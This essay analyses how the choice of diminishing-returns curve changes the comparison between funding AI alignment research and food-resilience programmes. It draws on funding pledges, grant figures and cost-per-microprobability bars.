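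The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme counts partly as alignment spending and partly as resilience spending, because it funds AI model safety as well as biosecurity, cybersecurity and work on AI's effects on young people. Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme. Counting all $130 million as alignment spending would increase the $1.5 billion total by only about 9 percent. Adding it all to Coefficient Giving's $150 million for biosecurity would lower the estimated marginal value of biosecurity money by 46 percent, compared with 18 percent if only a quarter were added. Until the foundation publishes a breakdown, miscounting the grants could distort the resilience estimate more than the alignment estimate.

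### Past, current and eventual spending

Two funders who agree on what belongs in a field may still total its spending over different periods. Whether ALLFED's 2025 budget cut raised or lowered the marginal value of its work depends on which period matters. If returns depend on yearly spending, halving the budget doubled the value of the next dollar. If they depend on everything spent so far, the value fell slightly, because ALLFED still added about $0.5 million to a total of roughly $3.2 million. That total combines its grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund up to mid-2022 with its spending in 2023 and 2024, and it may omit some money because ALLFED used to have a fiscal sponsor.

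The published models use the eventual total for AGI safety, meaning the work people will have done by the time risky systems arrive. This is right when a grant frees up another funder's money. Suppose a donor pays for an alignment project that Coefficient Giving would have funded next year. Coefficient Giving can then fund something else, so the donor's grant in effect adds the weakest project the field funds and starts the better one a year earlier.

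A donor who funds a project that nobody else would ever have funded adds the project's full value, however large the field becomes. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to AI safety grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. This is because Good Ventures declines some strong projects, and because some groups, such as a conservative policy group, may need donors who share their politics. Under logarithmic returns, funding these grants is equivalent to giving to a field half to a fifth as large. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it made the estimate, but its reasons are plausible and would still apply if Good Ventures gave much more.

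Expected money can also make a dollar more valuable today. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from the news site Transformer, describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who leads pathogen detection at the nonprofit SecureBio, that a donor who expects a charity to receive a lot of money next year should value a dollar more now. This works if the charity can use the dollar to prepare, or to do something that later money can't buy, but not if it would do the same project a year later with no loss.

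### What the pledges might add

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion in total, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. By October they were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, the pledges were worth $112 billion.

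*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. The pledge therefore covers about 1.34 billion shares, and its value changes by about $1.34 billion for each dollar the share price moves. It was worth about $118 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The price had moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading, enough to change the pledge's value by $40 billion.

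No field has received any of this money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing describes the pledges as not legally binding and leaves their timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. Anthropic has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund, which has no timetable for giving them away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more, which the company would match with about $53 billion, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

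Alignment research may get only a small part of this money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities for global health, poverty and animal welfare preparing for the same donors. Anthropic's recent commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is closer to AI safety but isn't alignment research.

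The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases combined, but has not published the split. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2026), expected it to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. If half of the $25 billion went to AI resilience and were shared equally among that programme's four areas, AI model safety would get about $3.1 billion, slightly more than the published models' figure for the whole AGI safety field. Biosecurity would get the same amount, about 20 times what Coefficient Giving had given to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

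Together, the Anthropic pledges and funds were worth about $260 billion in late November. If a tenth of that reached alignment research in time, the field could eventually spend around $30 billion, but 1 percent would add less than $3 billion.

A funder who is unsure whether large pledges will be paid should average the value of the next dollar under each forecast, rather than average the forecasts of field size. Suppose the eventual total is equally likely to be $3 billion, if the pledges fail, or $30 billion, if they are paid. The average is $16.5 billion, but under logarithmic returns the next dollar has the same expected value as it would in a field of about $5.5 billion. This is because each dollar is worth ten times as much if the pledges fail, so that possibility contributes ten times as much to the expected value. Large but doubtful pledges therefore lower the marginal value of alignment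 funding much less than their size suggests.

### Beyond the $3 billion assumption

In the Impact List exchange, Denkenberger argues that resilience will keep its lead because AGI safety will receive far more than $3 billion. Recent totals support that premise. Philanthropists will have committed about $2.5 billion from 2024 through 2026, based on Coefficient Giving's estimate for 2024 and the four funders' totals for the other two years. At the 2026 rate, the total would reach $10 billion in five more years, not counting work inside companies.

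The growth looks smaller when measured in years of work. At $400,000 a year, the model's $6 million career lasts 15 years, so its 500 careers amount to 7,500 years of work. About 1,100 people worked in AI safety in September 2025, and the field had grown by about 40 percent a year since 2022. A field that starts at that size and keeps growing at that rate would do about 12,000 years of work in five years, or 1.6 times the model's assumption. If a year of work still cost $400,000, the next dollar would be worth 62 percent of the model's estimate. If higher pay and more computing power doubled that cost, it would be worth 31 percent. Denkenberger is right that the value of the next dollar falls, but a tenfold fall requires either much faster growth in the amount of work or a much larger rise in its cost.

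A larger field lowers marginal value only if the coefficient stays the same, and several things may have raised it. Coefficient Giving says that progress in AI has raised the returns to technical safety work, partly by giving researchers better tools, and has made more qualified people interested in doing it. Someone who now thinks AI is more dangerous than in 2021 would also use a higher risk than the submodel's 5.4 percent. The submodel's highest values for risk and tractability give a twelvefold gain, which would more than offset a tenfold increase in spending. The evidence for better opportunities doesn't establish a change that large, but it makes it hard to argue that the coefficient hasn't changed.

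More spending should also lower the remaining risk, but only slightly in this model. Each doubling of work averts 3 percent of the bad scenarios, so growth from $3 billion to $30 billion would lower the risk from 5.4 percent to about 4.9 percent.

The case for resilience has changed too, because a food programme will have fewer years to matter if AGI arrives sooner. The table starts with the published ratio of resilient foods to AGI safety for the average dollar, and each later row adds another change to those above it. The last row assumes that the programme's yearly benefit stays the same for five years and then ends.

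| Change | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Published ratio | 20 | 10 |
| AGI safety field of $30 billion instead of $3 billion | 200 | 100 |
| AGI safety coefficient 12 times as high | 17 | 8 |
| Food programme useful for 5 years instead of 20 or about 75 | 4 | 0.6 |

The next dollar for resilient foods does more good than the average one, but its advantage is smaller than in 2022 because resilient foods have received more money since then. If the total so far is $4 million, the next dollar does about 7.5 times as much good as the average one in the survey version and 3.9 times as much in Sandberg's. After all the changes in the table, it would still do about 31 times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety in the survey version, and about twice as much in Sandberg's.

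Those figures depend on the $30 billion being certain. If there is an even chance that the field stays at $3 billion, the two ratios fall to about 6 and 0.4. Denkenberger's conclusion then holds with the survey's inputs but not with Sandberg's, under which the next dollar would go to AGI safety.

The coefficient for AGI safety matters even more under Buhl's lower estimate of the benefit of food pilots. In the published models, the median cost per microprobability for AGI safety is $2.5 million at $3 billion of spending, so it would be $25 million at $30 billion. Food pilots, at Buhl's $2.6 million, would be almost ten times as cost-effective. If the coefficient had also risen twelvefold, AGI safety would cost $2.1 million per microprobability and be slightly more cost-effective than food pilots.

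## How the choice of curve changes which field wins

The last comparison between food pilots and AGI safety assumed logarithmic returns. An example with round numbers shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In the example, alignment research has $3 billion in funding, 300 times the resilience program's $10 million. The example also assumes equal coefficients, meaning that the next dollar would do the same good in either field if both had the same funding.

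On a power-law curve, the next dollar then does 300^η times as much good in resilience as in alignment research. That is about 17 times as much at η = 0.5, 300 times at η = 1 and 90,000 times at η = 2. For the next dollar to do more good in alignment research, that field's coefficient must be more than 300^η times the one for resilience.

A funder who already has a view on the coefficients can solve for the steepness instead:

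break-even η = ln(ratio of coefficients) / ln(ratio of field sizes)

If alignment's coefficient is 10 times as high, the break-even η is ln 10 / ln 300, or about 0.40. Alignment research gets the next dollar if η is lower than that, and resilience gets it if η is higher. Estimates of η from studies of research grants run from 0.08 to 0.92, so they don't determine which field should get it. With a coefficient 100 times as high, the break-even rises to 0.81.

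A funder needs a curve only to extrapolate an estimate from one field size to another. On any smooth curve, marginal value is roughly what a 1 percent increase in funding buys, divided by its cost. That increase costs $30 million in alignment research and $100,000 in resilience. Whatever the value of η, the next dollar does equal good in both fields if the $30 million would reduce risk 300 times as much as the $100,000. A grantmaker who can judge what both sums would buy today doesn't need a curve. The curve matters to a grantmaker who knows only what a dollar achieved when alignment research had $10 million, and the gap between 17 and 90,000 comes from extrapolating that estimate across a 300-fold expansion.

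In the second case, resilience still has $10 million, so only the steepness of alignment's curve affects where the next dollar does more good. The steepness of resilience's curve starts to matter once a funder gives resilience a large grant.

### Saturation, full fields and unfinished programs

On the saturating exponential, the size of resilience's lead depends on how much money it takes to remove half of the removable risk. If that amount is X million dollars in both fields, and the most good that money can do is also the same, the next dollar does 2^(2,990/X) times as much good in resilience as in alignment. The table compares this curve with the others. In the saturating rows, the coefficient is the most good that money can do in the field.

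| Assumption | Resilience's lead with equal coefficients | Better use of the next dollar if alignment's coefficient is 10 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, η = 0.375 | 8.5 times | Alignment, by 1.2 times |
| Power law, η = 0.5 | 17 times | Resilience, by 1.7 times |
| Logarithmic, η = 1 | 300 times | Resilience, by 30 times |
| Power law, η = 2 | 90,000 times | Resilience, by 9,000 times |
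| Saturating, half the removable risk gone after $300 million | 1,000 times | Resilience, by 100 times |
| Saturating, half gone after $1 billion | 7.9 times | Alignment, by 1.3 times |
| Saturating, half gone after $10 billion | 1.2 times | Alignment, by 8.1 times |
| Alignment research has reached its absorptive capacity | Unlimited | Resilience |
| Resilience program is below a step | None | Alignment |

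Jones's baseline assumes that halving the risk takes a year's GDP. Under that assumption, one field leads the other by less than a hundredth of a percent, and field size hardly matters.

The resilience program's lead depends on the difference between the two budgets under the saturating curve, and on their ratio under the power law. If the program had $1 million instead of $10 million, its lead under the logarithm would grow from a factor of 300 to a factor of 3,000. Under the saturating curve that halves the risk after $1 billion, the lead would grow by less than 1 percent. Whether a tiny field has received $1 million or $10 million therefore matters only to people who accept something like the logarithm.

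If alignment research has certainly reached its capacity limit, the ranking reverses however high the field's coefficient is, because another dollar adds nothing that year. But funders are rarely certain of this. If returns are constant below the limit and there is a 30 percent chance that the field has reached it, the expected value of a dollar falls by 30 percent. To break even, alignment research then needs a coefficient only 1.4 times as high as it would without the limit. Spending on AI agents also reduces the limit's effect. If agents do 44 percent as much work per dollar as a new researcher, as the rough estimate from OpenAI's survey implies, alignment research breaks even with a coefficient 2.3 times as high, even when the field is full.

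A step-shaped curve counts against resilience when donors compare the value of the next dollar. If a resilience program would remove 1,000 microprobabilities of risk once it had $60 million, but none before then, and it had $10 million so far, the next dollar would remove no risk and alignment research would win. But a $50 million grant would complete the funding and remove risk at $50,000 per microprobability, about a twelfth of the $575,000 implied by the mean inputs for AGI safety. A donor with $5 million can rely on that figure only if other donors will pay the rest.

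A small grant can regain its value when the location of the step is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from $10 million to $110 million, each extra $1 million has a 1 percent chance of reaching it. That chance is worth 10 microprobabilities, at a cost of $100,000 each, so resilience leads again.

### From the next dollar to $100 million

A grant of $100 million increases alignment funding by about 3 percent but makes the resilience program 11 times as large. The marginal value of money in resilience falls 3.3-fold at η = 0.5, 11-fold at η = 1 and 121-fold at η = 2. In alignment research, it falls by 2 to 6 percent. The next table shows resilience's lead over alignment with equal coefficients. The middle column compares giving all $100 million to resilience with giving it all to alignment, and the last compares the hundred-millionth dollar for resilience with the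 next dollar for alignment.

| η | Next dollar | Average over $100 million | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 300 | 73 | 27 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 8,500 | 740 |

The best field for the next dollar can differ from the best field for a whole grant. With a coefficient 10 times as high for alignment and η at 0.5, the next dollar does 1.7 times as much good in resilience, but a $100 million grant does 24 percent more good in alignment. The best split is about $21 million for resilience and $79 million for alignment. Under logarithmic returns, resilience should get all $100 million and could take another $190 million before the next dollar did as much good in alignment.

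The same test applies to the published food programme, where the average dollar does 20 times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety in the survey version. If that average holds and the field grows from $1 million to $100 million, the curve alone determines the other two ratios.

| η for resilient foods | Next dollar's ratio to AGI safety | Last dollar's ratio to AGI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
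| 0.5 | 110 | 11 |
| 1 | 430 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AGI safety at every η in the table, but the last dollar does more good in AGI safety once η exceeds about 1.5. Faster diminishing returns therefore strengthen the case for a first grant to resilient foods and weaken the case for funding the whole resilient foods programme.

### Dividing a fixed total

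Suppose a funder could divide all the money afresh. If S_A and S_R are the budgets for alignment and resilience, and a_A and a_R are the coefficients, the marginal values are equal when

S_A / S_R = (a_A / a_R)^(1/η)

Each field should get money in proportion to its coefficient raised to the power 1/η. If alignment's coefficient is 10 times resilience's, alignment gets about 99 percent of the total at η = 0.5, 91 percent at η = 1 and 76 percent at η = 2. Out of $3.01 billion, resilience would get $30 million, $274 million or $723 million, all more than the $10 million it has now. At η = 0.375, resilience would get only $6.5 million, so its current funding would already be too high.

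When η is close to zero, the best split gives nearly all the funding to the field with the higher coefficient. As η rises, the split moves towards equal shares, because early dollars in each field become much more valuable than later ones.

The formula gives fixed shares only if both fields have the same η. Otherwise, the field with the lower η should get a larger share as the total budget grows. For example, suppose η is 0.5 for alignment and 1 for resilience, and the marginal values are equal when each field has $10 million. When alignment has $1 billion, resilience should have $100 million, or about 9 percent of the total. When alignment has $4 billion, resilience should have $200 million, or just under 5 percent.

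Choosing the wrong curve does less damage than a lead of 300 to 1 might suggest, because that lead applies only to the first dollars moved. If returns are logarithmic and the coefficients are 10 to 1, dividing the money as if η were 0.5 does as much good as the best split of a budget 12 percent smaller. Dividing it as if η were 2 is equivalent to losing 7 percent of the budget, and leaving resilience at $10 million is equivalent to losing about 20 percent, or roughly $590 million. A funder can't move money already spent, so in practice only new grants can correct an old imbalance.

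### Averaging over several curves

A funder who gives equal credence to η = 0.5, 1 and 2 might use the average, 1.17, and conclude that the next dollar does about 780 times as much good in resilience as in alignment research. Calculating the ratio for each value of η and then averaging the three ratios gives about 30,000 instead. More than 99 percent of that figure comes from the steepest curve, η = 2, which has only a third of the credence.

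A third answer comes from holding a different quantity fixed. Averaging the leads means taking the value of alignment's next dollar as known and using the curves to calculate the value of resilience's. If the funder instead knows what resilience's next dollar achieves, alignment's next dollar is worth 1/17, 1/300 or 1/90,000 as much, depending on the curve. These fractions average about 1/49, nearly all of it from the flattest curve. If alignment's coefficient were 100 times as high, alignment would win by a factor of two on this calculation but lose by a factor of 300 when the leads are averaged.

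The right calculation depends on which field the funder has direct evidence about. In either case, the funder should work out the expected risk reduction per dollar in each field before comparing the two. If the funder averages ratios instead, the curve that produces the largest ratio can determine the ranking.

Averaging costs causes a similar problem. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) includes estimates, made a few years earlier, of the cost-effectiveness of technical AI safety research. The median cost is $267,000 per microprobability, but the mean is about $940 million because the research achieves almost nothing in some simulations. The mean risk reduction per dollar corresponds to only $74,000 per microprobability, which is the relevant figure for a funder who wants to lower expected risk.

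Uncertainty about the curve matters less when a programme's total benefit is fixed. For the food programme, the next dollar is worth 5.5, 21.5 or 100 times the average dollar at the three values of η. These multipliers average 42, while the multiplier at the average η is 31. The steepest curve still accounts for most of that average, but it can't raise the answer a hundredfold.

### How a portfolio tool draws its curves

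Rethink Priorities (2026) based each curve in its Cross-Cause Fund model on internal assessments and input from outside experts and the managers of the charitable funds, rather than applying one law to a whole field. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* shows each curve as a multiplier on cost-effectiveness. The multiplier starts at 1, and at 0.5 each additional dollar buys half as much as the first.

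The curves can be far flatter than a logarithm that starts from a small base. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* mentions, as an example of what a model can test, a logarithmic curve on which cost-effectiveness falls a hundredfold after $100 million. On such a curve, a fund with a tenfold advantage over its rival would lose it after about $9 million. In the worked example with a $100 million budget, the biosecurity fund starts with roughly a tenfold advantage over the AI fund, and Rethink Priorities' model still gives it another $10 million after it has received $50 million. Its cost-effectiveness at that point must therefore be at least about a tenth of its starting level. On the steeper curve, the AI fund would probably have received money.

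The tool lets donors disagree about how much animals matter or how to treat risk, but Rethink Priorities holds the severity of diminishing returns (η) fixed across these worldviews. The recommended portfolio therefore reflects moral disagreement much better than disagreement about η. A donor who thinks the AI fund's curve is too steep would need to change the model's data.

The methods the tool uses to combine worldviews could also combine curves. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, biosecurity scores so high under a worldview with 20 percent credence that this worldview determines the whole $10 million allocation when the model averages scores. If the model instead divides the money among worldviews in proportion to their credence, biosecurity gets $2 million and global health gets $8 million.

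A funder choosing between alignment and resilience might give equal credence to η values of 0.375, 1 and 2, and use a coefficient 10 times as high for alignment. If each curve directs a third of a small budget, alignment gets one-third, because only the flattest curve (η = 0.375) favours it. If the funder instead knows what resilience's next dollar achieves and averages marginal values across the curves, resilience's average is about 2.5 times alignment's, so resilience gets the whole budget. Splitting the budget by credence limits the influence of one extreme curve, but it ignores how much is at stake if that curve is right.

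The tool would also miss programs that only work above a funding threshold. It allocates money $2 million at a time to whichever funds look best at that point, and Rethink Priorities models every intervention as becoming less effective as funding grows. A program that needs $50 million before it does any good would look worthless at $2 million and never receive the rest. The tool can also recommend more money than a fund can use. Rethink Priorities says some recommendations are several times a fund's current budget, so part of the money may be held back until good opportunities appear.

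At launch, the model included no fund that specialised in resilient foods, so it compares AI safety with biosecurity and nuclear policy. To add a food fund, someone would have to draw its diminishing-returns curve, and outsiders have tested these curves less than any other part of the published comparison.

### Using the last dollar as a bar

A funder that compares each grant with its last dollar, as Open Philanthropy does, doesn't have to guess a whole curve. Its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a bar of slightly over 2,000 for global health and wellbeing. This means each dollar granted should do at least as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year.

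One grant paid for a trial of statins, which are cheap cholesterol drugs, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff valued success at $54 billion in these units, put the chance of success at 40 percent and estimated the full cost at $7 million. That gave a return of about 3,000, which was enough to pass, and staff didn't need to know how much money tuberculosis research as a whole had received. More than a year later, Open Philanthropy would have lowered the chance of success to 30 percent and raised the time saved from one year to three. Even when a grant has good medical evidence, its estimated return can change a lot relative to the bar.

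Bars for existential risk are much rougher. NunoSempere derived an ambitious one by assuming that the people funding this work spent everything they had and eliminated the risk. Dividing their $3 billion to $15 billion by a total risk of 7 to 30 percent gives a mean of about $54,000 per microprobability. Projects that reduce risk for less than that deserve enthusiastic funding. At the other extreme, a worldwide effort employing 10 million to 100 million people gives a bar of about $30 million per microprobability, and projects above that bar should get no funding.

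Resilient foods can pass or fail a funder's bar depending on whose estimate the funder uses. In their reply to the evaluators, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that their $100 million programme would reduce risk by a median of 500 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is 100 microprobabilities, so that is $20,000 per microprobability, well within the ambitious bar. Buhl's estimate for food pilots is $2.6 million per microprobability. That is almost 50 times the ambitious bar and also above the $267,000 median for technical AI safety, but it easily passes the weakest bar. The disagreement is about what the pilots would achieve, so a different returns curve wouldn't resolve it.

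The $267,000 is also an average over the AI safety community's work so far, so if returns have diminished, it sets too strict a bar for the next dollar. If returns have grown logarithmically since the community was a hundredth of its present size, the marginal cost would be about $1.2 million per microprobability. NunoSempere chose technical AI safety research as a benchmark because it seemed able to take more money without a quick drop in value per dollar, and rejected the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, partly because its returns diminish steeply.

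Open Philanthropy's much weaker figure of $200 million per microprobability is probably a maximum price. NunoSempere reads it as the most a funder could pay before global development became a better use of the money, rather than the price of the best existential-risk projects the funder can still afford. NunoSempere compares this to headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but cost less than $500, so the owner has no reason to pay $6,000 for them.

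The ambitious bar should loosen as new money arrives, because the best projects run out. NunoSempere's range for total funding centres on about $9 billion. If another $26 billion became available (a tenth of what the Anthropic pledges and funds were worth in late November), the same division would put the bar at around $210,000 per microprobability. A funder who kept using $54,000 would reject projects that it should fund.

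A funder choosing between alignment and resilience can use the weakest alignment grant it expects to make as the standard for resilience projects, funding them one at a time as long as they beat it. This standard is nearly constant because alignment is the larger field, and moving $100 million changes its marginal value by only a few percent. If the weakest alignment grant costs $575,000 per microprobability, the $100,000 project to grow crops in a simulated nuclear winter has to remove at least 0.17 microprobabilities.
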